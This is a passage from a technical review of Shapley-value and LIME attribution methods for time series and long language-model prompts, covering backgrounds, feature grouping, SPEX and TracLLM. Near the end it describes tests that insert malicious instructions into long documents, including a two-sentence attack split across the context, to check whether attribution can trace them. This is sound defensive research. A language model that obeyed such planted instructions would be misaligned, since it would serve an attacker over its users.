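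Le Nguyen and Ifrim then measured the effect on attributions in a case where they could work out the correct values. They generated series of 200 steps that were silent except for two bursts of sine waves. A hand-written program counted the cycles in each burst and classified the series as positive if the two frequencies added up to more than 60. The correct attribution for each step in a burst was the burst's frequency minus 30, half the threshold, so a burst with a frequency of 20 counted against the positive class.

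The researchers explained 30 test series with five backgrounds, using a sliding window to group the time steps. They compared the results with the correct attributions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for no relation and −1 for opposite directions.

| Background | Program's average confidence in the background's class | Cosine similarity | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 1.00 | −0.17 | 0.06 s |
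| Average of the two class averages | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.07 s |
| Average training series | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.06 s |
| All training series | 0.62 | 0.91 | 5.95 s |
| Series on the threshold | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.07 s |

Le Nguyen and Ifrim conclude that the background should have an average predicted probability near 0.5. The two best results fit this advice, but confidence can't explain all the differences. The program's confidence was the same for the all-zero series and the average of the two class averages, yet their similarities were −0.17 and 0.65.

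The test also favours backgrounds near the threshold, because it defines the correct attributions by comparing each burst with half the threshold. An all-zero background compares each burst with silence. Adding a burst to silence can only raise the total frequency, so no burst can count against the positive class. When the researchers explained the total frequency itself, with zero as the reference value, the all-zero background gave a similarity of 0.92. An all-zero background is reasonable when the user wants a comparison with silence.

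*An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues, 2025) found much smaller differences on real data when comparing an all-zero background with the average training series on five datasets and four classifiers. The two backgrounds usually scored about the same, and where they clearly differed, the average series was generally better.

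Real data rarely come with known attributions, so Papadeas and colleagues judged the explanations by replacing the highest-scoring time steps and watching how the model's output changed. This test also requires replacement values. For one classifier on a dataset of hand movements, the average background did better when the test inserted values from the opposite class, while the all-zero background did better when it inserted random noise or averages.

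Replacing removed values with ones that fit the rest of the signal would avoid many impossible inputs. *ShapeX* (2025) proposes a linear fill for removed segments. *DynSHAP* (2026), a method for models that predict patients' survival over time, draws each missing value from a linear model of all the variables at the previous time step, plus random noise. Because this ignores later values, if hour 4 is missing and hour 5 is present, the value drawn for hour 4 may not lead smoothly to the one at hour 5.

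Conditional replacements like these can also credit time steps that the model never uses. An analyst who wants to know which steps it uses may prefer the simple average, despite its unrealistic signals. Conditional replacement is better for finding which periods of a patient's record contain useful information.

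## Grouping features into windows, segments and regions

Much of the difficulty with time series comes from having thousands of features that each contribute little to the output. *Grouping* reduces their number by keeping or removing several features together and giving them one shared attribution. Combining d features into g groups reduces the number of coalitions from 2^d to 2^g. For example, dividing an hour of one-minute readings into six ten-minute windows reduces it from about 10¹⁸ to 64. An analyst can evaluate all of these, so the windows' Shapley values have no sampling error.

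### What a group's score measures

Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, apply the Shapley formula to groups as if each one were a single feature. The score of group A is

φ_A = Σ t!(g − t − 1)!/g! · (v(T ∪ A) − v(T))

where the sum runs over all collections T of the other groups, and t is the number of groups in T. With 50 features in five groups, the sum has 16 terms instead of about 6 × 10¹⁴. The group scores still add up to the prediction minus the baseline output.

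A group's score can differ from the sum of its members' scores. Suppose a game is worth 1 when features a, b and c are all present and 0 otherwise. Each feature completes the set in a third of all orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3. If a and b are grouped, the group and c each complete the set in one of the two possible orders, so each gets 1/2. The separate scores of a and b add up to 2/3.

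The same reasoning applies to any effect that requires several features at once. Shapley values divide the effect equally among those features, while group scores divide it equally among the groups that contain them. If the effect requires two features, both methods give one group all of it when the features share a group, and give two groups half each when they don't. A group's score can therefore differ from the sum of its features' Shapley values only when the value function contains interactions among three or more features.

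Jullum and colleagues use the conditional average, which can create interactions in the value function that the model lacks. They prove that a group's score equals the sum of its features' scores if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each group, and the groups are statistically independent. With a fixed baseline, the groups don't need to be independent.

Jullum and colleagues see no reason to prefer the sums, which aren't proper Shapley values for the groups and require computing every individual score first. But sums have the advantage of staying consistent when the analyst changes the grouping. The sum for an hour always equals the sums for its two half-hours added together. Group scores don't always add up this way, as the example with a, b and c shows.

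Jullum and colleagues suggest grouping features by meaning or by statistical dependence. Grouping by meaning might give a model of house prices one group for the building, one for its location and one for past sales. Grouping by dependence puts features that carry much the same information together, so that their joint contribution isn't split into many small scores. The researchers say there is no gold standard for choosing groups and suggest explaining the same prediction with several groupings.

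### Owen values

Owen values give each feature its own score but account for the groups by averaging the feature's contribution over only those orders in which the members of each group enter one after another. In the example, four orders qualify: abc, bac, cab and cba. Feature c completes the set in two of them, and a and b in one each, so the Owen values are 1/4 for a, 1/4 for b and 1/2 for c. The scores within each group always add up to the group's Shapley value.

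This calculation needs only the coalitions in which at most one group is partly present. For 60 features in six groups of ten, there are about 196,000 such coalitions, and evaluating them at one millisecond each takes just over three minutes. The SHAP library's Partition explainer applies the same idea to a tree of nested groups.

Owen values restore some of the lost detail, but they still depend on the grouping. Feature c gets 1/2 instead of 1/3 only because a and b share a group.

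### Image regions

LIME and SHAP explanations of images normally use groups too. A 224 by 224 photograph has 50,176 pixels, and scoring each one separately would be impractical. The groups are often patches of similar colour, known as *superpixels*. Sixteen regions give 65,536 coalitions, few enough that the benchmark of estimators in an earlier section could include exact values for an image model.

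A region's score doesn't show which of its pixels mattered. If one region covers a dog's ear and part of the fence behind it, a high score could come from either. Superpixel boundaries also follow the colours of the picture, so slight noise can move them. The explanation then changes partly because the regions have changed, which may be why LIME's explanations of noisy digits changed so much in Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's tests.

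### Fixed, sliding and dynamic windows

WindowSHAP, the method that Nayebi and colleagues developed for clinical time series, groups neighbouring time steps separately for each variable. It has three versions.

Stationary WindowSHAP, the fixed version, divides the series into windows of equal length and scores them with KernelSHAP. On the brain-injury records, merging every ten hourly steps reduces the features from 7,440 to 744, and Nayebi and colleagues report that this cut processor time by 80%.

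KernelSHAP's default number of masks can account for almost all of that saving, since it falls by 79%, from 16,928 for 7,440 features to 3,536 for 744. The number of masks per feature still rises from 2.3 to 4.8, so the estimates should also be less noisy. But 744 features are still far too many for an exact calculation.

The 104 seconds given earlier for ungrouped KernelSHAP on these records should probably read 10⁴ seconds, or about 2.8 hours. Text copies of the paper lose superscripts (2^(D−1) appears as 2D−1), and the longer time fits the workload better. At eight bytes per number, the reported 90 GB of memory would hold the masked inputs for about 90 background rows. To process them all in 104 seconds, the recurrent network would have to read about 15,000 five-day patient records per second. If the time was 10⁴ seconds, the 80% saving reduces it to about 33 minutes.

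Fixed windows can give poor explanations for time steps near a window boundary, so Sliding WindowSHAP moves a window along the series in small steps. At each position, it divides every variable into the part inside the window and the part outside, then scores both. A time step's final score is the average score of the windows that contain it, divided by the window length.

Dynamic WindowSHAP chooses the window lengths as it runs:

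1. Treat each variable's whole series as one window.
2. Calculate the Shapley values of all the windows.
3. Split every window whose value exceeds a threshold into two halves.
4. Repeat until no value exceeds the threshold or the number of windows reaches a limit.

For one intensive-care patient, this version divided the heart-rate series into two windows. The earlier window counted towards a prediction of survival, and the later one, when the heart rate was higher, counted towards a prediction of death. KernelSHAP instead gave positive and negative scores to scattered single hours.

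Nayebi and colleagues argue that opposite scores at neighbouring steps often cancel out within a window, and that this correctly shows the window to be unimportant. They are right if the scores are sampling noise. But if the opposite effects are real, Dynamic WindowSHAP may never split the window that contains them, just as TimeSHAP can merge old events whose contributions cancel.

The threshold is also hard to set. The scores add up to the prediction minus the baseline output, so a threshold that gives a detailed explanation for a high-risk patient may give almost none for a patient whose prediction is near the baseline. Nayebi and colleagues list this as a limitation, and also note that the fixed version uses the same window length for every variable. A single length is a limitation because heart rate can change within minutes, while a laboratory value may stay the same for a day.

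WindowSHAP usually did better than KernelSHAP in the same tests that compared it with TimeSHAP. On the brain-pressure recordings, the model's error increased more than twice as much with WindowSHAP as with KernelSHAP. On the intensive-care records, KernelSHAP did slightly better on one of the two measures. Those records have 1,248 features, the fewest of the three datasets, so they get the most masks per feature at the default budget. KernelSHAP's worse results elsewhere may therefore come largely from sampling noise, and a larger budget might have reduced the difference.

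### Scoring each window against the rest

TSHAP, from Le Nguyen and Ifrim, also slides a window along the series, but it calculates each window's Shapley value directly. It treats the window as one feature and all the other time steps as a second, so four model runs are enough, as with TimeSHAP's old and recent blocks:

φ(w) = ½ · (f(x) − f(x without w) + f(only w) − f)

Each additional window takes two more model runs. A 200-step series with 20-step windows that move five steps at a time has 37 windows, and explaining it with a single background series takes 76 model runs.

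TSHAP's values are exact for this two-part problem, but they can differ from the Shapley values computed over all the windows together. Suppose a series has three windows and the model outputs 1 only when all three are present. Removing any one window lowers the output to 0, and any one alone also gives 0, so TSHAP scores each window at ½ · (1 − 0 + 0 − 0) = 1/2. The scores add up to 1.5, although the output is 1. Computing Shapley values over all three windows together would give each window 1/3. The two methods agree if no more than two windows interact at once.

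Le Nguyen and Ifrim compared TSHAP with other methods on the previous section's artificial series, which contain two bursts of sine waves. In the table below, precision is the share of highlighted time steps that were relevant in the direction shown, and recall is the share of relevant steps that the method found. Each running time is the total for 30 series, with all 30 training series as background.

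| Method | Cosine similarity to correct scores | Precision | Recall | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSHAP, sliding window | 0.906 | 0.486 | 0.975 | 5.95 s |
| TSHAP, regions of interest | 0.900 | 0.952 | 0.780 | 5.95 s |
| WindowSHAP, fixed | 0.802 | 0.614 | 0.946 | 534 s |
| WindowSHAP, sliding | 0.909 | 0.542 | 0.975 | 9.32 s |
| WindowSHAP, dynamic | 0.534 | 0.534 | 0.694 | 55.9 s |
| Permutation sampling, ten segments | 0.801 | 0.614 | 0.946 | 7.86 s |
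| Removing one of ten segments at a time | 0.810 | 0.611 | 0.950 | 0.39 s |

TSHAP was about 90 times faster than fixed-window WindowSHAP, but that comparison overstates the advantage of the two-part calculation. Permutation sampling with ten segments gave almost the same results as fixed-window WindowSHAP in 7.86 seconds. Sliding WindowSHAP, which divides a single-variable series into the same two parts as TSHAP, took 9.32 seconds and was about as accurate. Removing one segment at a time took 0.39 seconds and did slightly better than fixed-window WindowSHAP on cosine similarity, although it can miss information that segments share.

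Sliding windows have low precision because they overlap. A silent time step next to a burst shares several windows with it and gets part of its score. The regions-of-interest version of TSHAP reduces this by keeping only the windows whose scores are more than 10% of the largest. It joins neighbouring windows into regions, scores each region against everything outside it and gives all other steps a score of zero. Precision nearly doubled to 0.952, but the method missed more of the relevant steps.

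The results on five real datasets were less clear. Le Nguyen and Ifrim changed the highest-scoring tenth of each series and measured whether the prediction moved in the expected direction. TSHAP's sliding-window version had the highest average score, 0.213, compared with 0.194 for sliding WindowSHAP and 0.153 for fixed windows. But on the Wine dataset it scored 0.059, while random attributions scored 0.154. The test replaced the chosen steps with zeros, and the same paper showed that zeros often carry information for time-series classifiers.

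Running times also differed greatly on the real data, where the two versions of TSHAP together took seven minutes and fixed-window WindowSHAP took more than five hours.

### How many segments, and where to cut

Dividing a series into segments assumes that neighbouring time steps affect the model in similar ways, which *timeXplain* (Mujkanovic, Doskoč and colleagues, 2020) calls the coherence assumption. If a segment is too long, it can contain several separate peaks, or a short important stretch surrounded by irrelevant steps. If segments are too short, there are so many that a regression on a limited number of masks gives noisy scores.

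The explanation can't show whether the assumption was right, because the method treats each segment as one feature and gives all its steps the same score. A flat stretch in the plot is therefore not evidence that the model used every step in it. Mujkanovic and colleagues recommend a moderate number of segments. In their experiments, they used 1,000 masks and one segment for every five time steps, up to 30 segments. A series of 150 steps therefore had 30 segments and about 33 masks per segment.

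Features can be grouped by frequency as well as by time. A model that detects a faulty pump from a constant vibration may respond to a frequency present throughout the recording, so dividing the recording into time segments would spread the credit over all of them. Mujkanovic and colleagues also group the signal into frequency bands and filter out the bands that a mask removes. The bands are narrow at low frequencies, which usually carry more information, and wider at high ones.

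Papadeas and colleagues tested whether the placement of segment boundaries matters. They compared equal-length segments with those from seven algorithms that place boundaries where the signal changes, such as where its average shifts or a repeating pattern stops. They used the same five datasets and four classifiers as in their comparison of backgrounds, with series of 150 to 4,767 time steps and up to eight variables. They estimated Shapley values for the segments and evaluated the explanations with two tests.

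For most combinations of dataset and classifier, the choice of segmentation algorithm made little difference. Equal-length segments matched or beat most alternatives and took almost no time to compute. Papadeas and colleagues explain that the algorithms often produced segments of similar lengths on all but one dataset.

They conclude that the number of segments matters more than the method that creates them. Their charts compare methods, backgrounds and tests but don't show explanation quality for different numbers of segments, so their results support the point about methods more directly than the point about number. The importance of the number fits the trade-off that Mujkanovic and colleagues describe, since more segments mean finer detail but fewer masks for each one.

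The exception was a set of 4,767-step recordings of starlight from the Kepler space telescope. Three of the algorithms split these into a mix of very long and very short segments. For one neural network, these uneven segments did worse than the others in a test that replaced time steps with random noise and used an all-zero background. They did better when the test inserted the overall average instead.

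The two main tests also disagreed. InterpretTime replaces time steps with noise or averages and ignores steps with negative scores. AUC Difference inserts values from the average series of another class and ranks steps by the size of their scores, regardless of sign. On the Kepler data, AUC Difference gave similar results for most segmentations, while InterpretTime showed clear differences that depended on the replacement values. Papadeas and colleagues suspect that InterpretTime is unreliable for classifiers that haven't trained on noisy data, so small differences between segmentations on that test mean little.

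### Dividing a segment's score among its steps

These tests require a score for every time step, but a segment has only one score. Copying that score to each step makes long segments look too important. Suppose a segment of 100 steps has a score of 0.4 and a segment of 10 steps has 0.2. If each step gets its segment's full score, steps in the long segment rank higher, and the scores add up to 42 instead of 0.6. Dividing each segment's score by its length gives 0.004 per step in the long segment and 0.02 in the short one, so the ranking reverses and the total is correct.

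Papadeas and colleagues found that dividing each segment's score by its length improved the test results in most cases, especially for algorithms that produce uneven segments. WindowSHAP and TSHAP already divide scores this way. When segments are equal in length, the division doesn't change their ranking because every score is divided by the same number.

The division makes the total correct, but it still assumes that every step in a segment contributed equally. An hour in which one reading triggered an alarm gets the same flat score as an hour in which every reading was slightly high.

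### Grouping variables as well as time

Time windows leave the variables separate, so a record with 62 variables still has at least 62 features. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (Kim and Park, 2026) groups the variables too. It measures how strongly each pair of variables is related in the training data, including nonlinear dependence, and groups those that are closely related. For each group, it then cuts the series where it detects a change in the distribution of values. Each feature in the explanation is one group of variables over one stretch of time.

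This reduced the number of features by an average of 96.9% across four datasets. The table also lists the running time per explanation at M = 50, the largest budget tested.

| Dataset | Original features | Average after grouping | KernelSHAP | GroupSegment-SHAP | TimeSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone motion sensors | 1,152 | 35.8 | 0.022 s | 0.176 s | 0.281 s |
| Electricity transformer | 672 | 24.0 | 0.026 s | 0.473 s | 2.00 s |
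| Heart recordings | 12,000 | 31.8 | 0.083 s | 2.38 s | 29.7 s |
| S&P 500 share index | 220 | 11.9 | 0.027 s | 1.19 s | 2.81 s |

GroupSegment-SHAP was faster than TimeSHAP but 8 to 44 times slower than KernelSHAP, even though it had far fewer features. Part of the extra time goes into finding the segments, which it repeats for every input.

The methods may also have used unequal numbers of model queries. Kim and Park describe M as the same number of queries for every method, but their algorithm evaluates every group in each of M random orders, which would take about 1,200 model runs for the transformer data. If KernelSHAP used 50 masks for 672 features, it had far too few to estimate their scores. In that case, its short running time is weak evidence of how long a usable KernelSHAP explanation would take.

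The comparison of quality has the same problem. In a test that removed the highest-scoring values and measured how much the model's error increased, GroupSegment-SHAP came first on all four datasets and KernelSHAP came last. The other grouping methods are a closer comparison. On the transformer data, GroupSegment-SHAP scored 26.5, TSHAP 24.4 and WindowSHAP 17.3.

A further experiment on that dataset helps separate the effect of grouping variables from the effect of choosing segment boundaries. The next table gives scores on the same kind of test, where higher is better. The number of fixed windows equals the number of segments that the boundary search found.

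| Variables | Boundaries where the data change | Fixed windows |
|---|---|---|
| Grouped | 25.9 | 23.3 |
| Separate | 18.2 | 20.8 |

Grouping the variables improved the results with both kinds of boundary. Searching for boundaries improved the results when the variables were grouped but worsened them when the variables were separate. This fits Papadeas and colleagues' finding that equal-length segments are hard to improve on.

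Kim and Park also changed the background data ten times and compared the resulting explanations. The explanations from GroupSegment-SHAP stayed very similar on all four datasets, while those from KernelSHAP changed the most. Averaging over larger groups should make explanations more stable, but the test used only one input per dataset.

The method can produce surprising groups. For the share index, it grouped each day's opening, lowest and closing prices but put the highest price in a group of its own, although all four usually move together. The search for time boundaries is another source of variation. It uses 50 random shuffles of the data to decide whether a change is large enough to count, so a borderline boundary may appear in one run but not the next unless the analyst fixes the random seed.

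### Learning the segments from examples

The boundary-finding algorithms that Papadeas and colleagues tested divide the signal without using information about the classifier's task. *ShapeX* instead learns short patterns, called shapelets, that help distinguish the classes in the training data. To explain a new series, it finds the places that closely match each pattern, treats them as segments and estimates their Shapley values. To save time, it evaluates only coalitions of connected segments, so it can miss interactions between distant ones.

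On heart recordings with known important regions, the method scored 0.72 on a measure that combines precision and recall, compared with 0.66 for the next-best method. Using the raw pattern matches without turning them into segments lowered the combined score only slightly, to 0.70, but cut recall from 0.70 to 0.38. This suggests the segments helped mainly by covering more of the important regions.

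Replacing the learned segments with equal-length ones made the explanations worse on two other datasets. This differs from Papadeas and colleagues' result, perhaps because shapelets depend on the classes while the other algorithms detect only changes in the signal. The two studies also used different tests and classifiers, so they don't show how much better learned segments are in general.

Learning the patterns requires a separate training stage, and the user has to choose the number and length of the patterns and how closely a segment must match them. The method also handles only one variable at a time.

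A more basic risk arises because the patterns are learned from the correct class labels, while the explanation is supposed to describe the model. If a classifier relies on an irrelevant signal, such as interference from one hospital's equipment, the learned patterns may not include it. Time steps that match no pattern belong to no segment, so the explanation could fail to show developers that the classifier relies on this signal.

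### When a boundary cuts through a pattern

Grouping reduces sampling error, but the scores then depend on the choice of groups. Suppose a model outputs 1 only if all ten readings from minute 21 to minute 30 are present, and ignores the rest of the hour. Each of the ten readings has a Shapley value of 0.1. If one window covers exactly these minutes, it gets a score of 1, and dividing that score by ten gives the correct value for each reading.

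Moving the boundaries by one minute changes the result. One window now covers minutes 20 to 29 and the next, minutes 30 to 39. The model needs both, so each gets 1/2, or 0.05 per reading. Ten readings that the model doesn't use, at minute 20 and minutes 31 to 39, therefore get half of the credit. The calculation is exact in both cases, so rerunning it won't reveal the problem.

This is a form of setting dependence, and an analyst can check for it by moving the boundaries. Shifting the boundaries of six ten-minute windows by five minutes gives five full windows and a half-window at each end. These seven windows have 128 coalitions and the original six have 64, so computing both explanations takes only 192 evaluations of the value function. If the important period moves or its score changes sharply, the analyst can use smaller windows there and keep larger ones elsewhere.

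## Explaining long texts given to language models

A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. If every token in a prompt is a feature, one page has several hundred features and a long report has tens of thousands. LIME and SHAP must run the model for each mask, and the model may have billions of parameters. The output is also text, and the model may word it differently each time.

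### Turning an answer into a number

LIME and SHAP need a value function that returns a number. The usual solution is to keep the model's original answer and measure how likely the model is to produce it from the masked prompt. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, use the average log-probability:

v(S) = (1/ℓ) · Σ log p(yₜ | masked prompt, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

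where y₁ to y_ℓ are the tokens of the original answer. The model writes nothing new. It reads the masked prompt followed by the original answer and assigns a probability to each token of that answer. If a two-token answer has probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 given the full prompt, v is −0.16. If removing a passage lowers the first probability to 0.3, v falls to −0.71.

Averaging over the tokens of a long answer can hide an important effect. If only one date in a 50-token answer depends on a passage, averaging divides the effect of removing that passage by 50. *ContextCite* (2024) reduces this problem in its experiments by splitting answers into sentences and explaining each sentence separately.

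Some commercial services return only text, so the analyst has to generate a new answer from each masked prompt and measure how similar it is to the original answer. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared several similarity measures and found that the ranking of the input's parts depended on the measure. Explanations based on log-probability did well whichever measure was used for testing, so the researchers recommend log-probability where it is available.

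### When the model answers at random

Scoring a fixed answer involves no random choice of words, so the same mask gives the same value each time, apart from rounding. Generating a new answer usually involves chance, so the value can vary. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) analyses how this affects Shapley values. The attributions add up to the correct total only because the value v(S) of each intermediate coalition S enters the sum with both a plus and a minus sign and cancels out. If the software generates a new answer every time it needs v(S), the two values differ and the total is usually wrong.

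Storing one answer per coalition and reusing it restores the correct total. For ten features, it also cuts model runs from 10,240 to 1,024. However, Naudot and colleagues warn that stored answers make the model look less random than it is. An analyst who clears the stored answers and starts again can get a different explanation.

Averaging several answers per coalition reduces this noise, but it helps far more for some coalitions than for others. Suppose generation adds independent noise of the same size to every coalition's value. With ten features, 86% of the resulting variance in a feature's exact Shapley value comes from four coalitions: the empty one, the feature alone, the other nine features, and all ten. Each has a weight of 1/10 in the Shapley formula, while no other coalition's weight exceeds 1/90. There are only 22 such coalitions across all ten features. Generating ten answers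 instead of one for each of them adds 198 runs to the original 1,024 and removes more than three-quarters of the noise variance.

Naudot and colleagues tested their methods on GPT-4.1-mini with prompts that listed 4 to 10 symptoms, far fewer features than a long document has. They note that the method is harder to use with reasoning models, because each run includes the model's intermediate thinking. Keeping the original reasoning in place and scoring only the final answer would take less computation, but the reasoning may repeat the evidence that the mask removes.

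### The cost of explaining a 2,000-token prompt

Suppose an analyst scores a fixed answer, uses permutation sampling with 100 random orders, and removes text by deleting it from the prompt. Each model run takes 0.1 seconds. The table compares scoring every token with scoring 40 passages of 50 tokens each.

| | 2,000 tokens | 40 passages |
|---|---|---|
| Model runs | about 200,000 | about 3,900 |
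| Time | 5.6 hours | 6.5 minutes |
| Prompt tokens read | 200 million | 3.9 million |
| Average score if all features share an output of 1 | 0.0005 | 0.025 |

A standard error of 0.001 would be twice the average token's score but only 4% of the average passage's score. But 40 passages form about a trillion coalitions, so the analyst still has to sample coalitions.

For this prompt, KernelSHAP's default budget gives about three masks per token, or 53 per passage. Token scores from small samples are unreliable. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) describes sampled Shapley values for text classifiers as highly sensitive to the random seed. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) applies LIME to whole sentences instead of tokens. Its prompts have about 15 to 24 sentences, so its maximum budget of 1,000 masks gives at least 40 per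 sentence.

### How SPEX searches for interactions

An answer often depends on only a few parts of the prompt. *ContextCite* therefore fits a sparse linear surrogate, which sets most scores to zero and so needs relatively few masks. But a linear surrogate can't represent interactions between words. In "Her acting never fails to impress", removing either "never" or "fails" turns praise into criticism, while removing both leaves praise.

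Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, look for such interactions directly. They use the same Fourier terms as OddSHAP, with one term for every possible group of features. SPEX assumes that only a few of these terms have large coefficients and that each large term involves only a few features. It finds them in four steps:

1. Run the model on 256 planned masks. Combining the outputs sorts all the Fourier terms into 256 bins and gives the sum of the coefficients in each bin. If few terms are large, many bins contain only one of them.
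2. Switch a chosen set of features in all 256 masks, so that kept features become removed and removed ones become kept. A term's coefficient changes sign if the switched set contains an odd number of the features in its group.
3. Repeat this with other sets and use the pattern of signs to work out which features are in the group. SPEX takes the sets from an error-correcting code, so about 5 · log₂ d of them are enough even if noise reverses a few signs.
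4. Subtract the terms found from the other bins that contain them. This can leave a single large term in more bins, so the search continues.

For example, if the only large term in a bin belongs to features 3 and 7, switching feature 3 alone reverses the sign, but switching feature 5 or switching both 3 and 7 leaves it unchanged.

SPEX uses three independent sets of bins, so it needs roughly 3 · 256 · 5 · log₂ d model runs. This number grows slowly with the number of features. SPEX needs 31,488 runs for about 100 to 200 features and 43,008 for about 1,000 to 2,000. At 0.1 seconds each, 43,008 runs take 72 minutes.

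Kang and colleagues tested how well each explanation predicted the model's output on 10,000 new random masks. They measured this with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average.

| Task and model | Input length | SPEX | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, DistilBERT | 128–255 words | 0.82 | 0.63 | −3.94 |
| Film reviews, DistilBERT | 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | −17.31 |
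| Questions about a passage, Llama-3.2-3B | 512–1,023 words | 0.55 | 0.46 | −0.23 |
| Questions about several articles, Llama-3.2-3B | 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | −0.31 |

As Kang and colleagues point out, Shapley values divide up the output for the full input and aren't meant to predict outputs for random masks. SHAP's negative scores therefore don't show that those values were wrong. The comparison with LIME is more informative, and SPEX's lead there is moderate. DistilBERT normally accepts at most 512 tokens, so many words in the longest reviews may have had no effect on its output. The Llama results are better evidence of how SPEX handles long inputs.

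### Fewer runs with ProxySPEX

In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced the number of runs by also assuming that if a group of features has a large Fourier term, its smaller subgroups usually do too. They checked this on film reviews and image captions. When they dropped one feature from a group with a large term, the remaining group also had a large term more than 80% of the time on average.

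ProxySPEX runs the model on randomly masked copies of the text, fits boosted trees to the outputs and converts the trees into Fourier terms. Boosted trees learn hierarchical interactions between features well because a tree splits on one feature and then adds others below it. ProxySPEX keeps only the largest Fourier terms, and about 200 were enough in the paper's tests.

ProxySPEX matched SPEX's accuracy with about a tenth of the model runs. Its explanations predicted the model's outputs about 15% to 25% better than sparse linear explanations did. The total time fell less sharply than the number of runs, to about a third of SPEX's for film reviews. The longest inputs had 512 words.

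Butler and colleagues' method may lose its advantage over SPEX on much longer prompts. They used between 2 and 8 times d · log₂ d masks for a prompt of d words. For 10,000 words, the lower figure gives about 266,000 runs, while SPEX's formula gives about 51,000. Neither formula guarantees an accurate explanation at that length, and SPEX would need more bins if longer prompts had more large terms.

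An analyst can calculate Shapley values directly from ProxySPEX's trees, but Fumagalli and colleagues note that these values can stay biased no matter how many masks the method uses.

### Scoring passages before sentences

Another way to reduce the number of model runs is to score large pieces of text first and then look more closely at the important ones. Monteiro Paes and colleagues score sentences, then divide the highest-scoring ones into phrases or words. They tested this on inputs such as news articles, using models that are now old. Their LIME variant identified influential text better than the SHAP library's method for nested groups in all five combinations of model and dataset, though the lead was small in three. *The Why Behind the Action* (2026) applies the same idea to AI agents, scoring the steps that led to an action and then the sentences within the most important steps.

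Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, repeat the narrowing until only single passages remain:

1. Divide the context into more than K groups, where K is the number of passages to find.
2. Score each group, for example with a Shapley value.
3. Keep the K highest-scoring groups and delete the rest from the context.
4. Split each remaining group in half and repeat.

With 200 passages, K = 5 and 20 random orders per round, this takes about 1,050 model runs, compared with about 3,980 for scoring every passage directly. The context also shrinks after each round, so the model processes about a tenth as much text.

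Wang and colleagues tested TracLLM on Llama-3.1-8B with documents that averaged between 10,614 and 18,409 words. They inserted a malicious instruction at five places in each document and divided the text into 100-word passages. The table gives precision, the share of reported passages that contained part of an instruction. NarrativeQA has the longest documents.

| Method | MuSiQue | NarrativeQA | QMSum | Time, NarrativeQA |
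|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each passage on its own | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 5 s |
| Removing one passage at a time | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 464 s |
| Permutation sampling, 5 orders | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 1,043 s |
| LIME, 500 masks | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 648 s |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 645 s |

TracLLM was clearly more accurate than LIME and permutation sampling, and its running time was similar or shorter. But permutation sampling used only five orderings, and at the same speed, 100 would have taken about 5.8 hours per document.

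The simplest method took about five seconds and did almost as well as TracLLM. It gives the model one passage at a time and measures how likely the original answer is. This works here because each inserted instruction is enough by itself to produce the wrong answer. TracLLM can combine this score with others by taking the highest, so the table doesn't show how much of its accuracy came from the coarse-to-fine search.

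### Methods that look inside the model

An analyst with access to a model's internal calculations can avoid many of these runs. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) trained a method to predict a token's influence from the model's attention weights. It performed about as well as methods that remove text many times, with much less computation.

Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, estimate the effect of removing each token on its own. Calculating this directly would take 2,000 runs for 2,000 tokens. Their method instead allows a token to be partly present. One gradient calculation approximates the effect of slightly fading each token, and gradients along random directions correct for the difference between slight fading and full removal. The number of model evaluations depends on the accuracy required,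 not the length of the prompt.

This guarantee holds only if the model's output changes smoothly enough as tokens fade. Liaw and colleagues found results consistent with this on Llama-3.2-1B, a small model, but they note that some ways of fading tokens don't meet this condition. Each evaluation also takes more computation than an ordinary run.

### Few tests of repeatability

TracLLM had the longest inputs in these tests and scored them in 100-word passages. SPEX scored individual words in texts of up to 2,047 words. The main comparisons in both papers measure accuracy, not how much two explanations of the same prompt would differ.

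*Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (2026) measures the stability of explanations when the input is altered, not across repeated runs. It scored words by removing them one at a time, then compared the five highest-scoring words before and after each alteration. The average Jaccard index was 0.62 for BERT and 0.89 for Llama 70B. On 180 film-review examples with BERT, the index was 0.51 for LIME and 0.55 for removing one word at a time. LIME's random sampling may explain some of the difference.

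### Evidence that works only in combination

Wang and colleagues describe an attack that uses two sentences. One is an instruction to output Bob's favourite phrase, and the other, elsewhere in the context, gives the phrase. Scoring each passage on its own would miss both sentences because neither produces the answer alone.

When an output depends on two sentences together, Shapley values give each half the credit. Wang and colleagues proved that TracLLM with exact Shapley values finds all the necessary texts in such cases, as long as K is at least the number of necessary texts. It can fail when the values are estimated from sampled orders, because a group gets credit only in orders where it comes after the other necessary group. With five random orders, there is a 1 in 16 chance that one of the two groups never comes after the other. That group then scores zero, like the irrelevant groups,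 and TracLLM may delete it.

Setting K too low causes a worse failure. If an answer needs eight passages in eight different groups and K is 5, TracLLM deletes three of those passages in the first round. No later mask can then produce the answer, so the remaining scores are mostly noise, but TracLLM still returns five passages.

SPEX and ProxySPEX can find two sentences that matter only together, because a quarter of random masks keep both. But if an answer needs ten sentences, only 1 in 1,024 random masks keeps them all. The effect is spread over 1,024 equally small Fourier terms, about four for each of SPEX's bins, so SPEX can't isolate them. For 512 features, ProxySPEX uses 9,216 masks at its smallest budget, and only about nine of them would keep all ten sentences.

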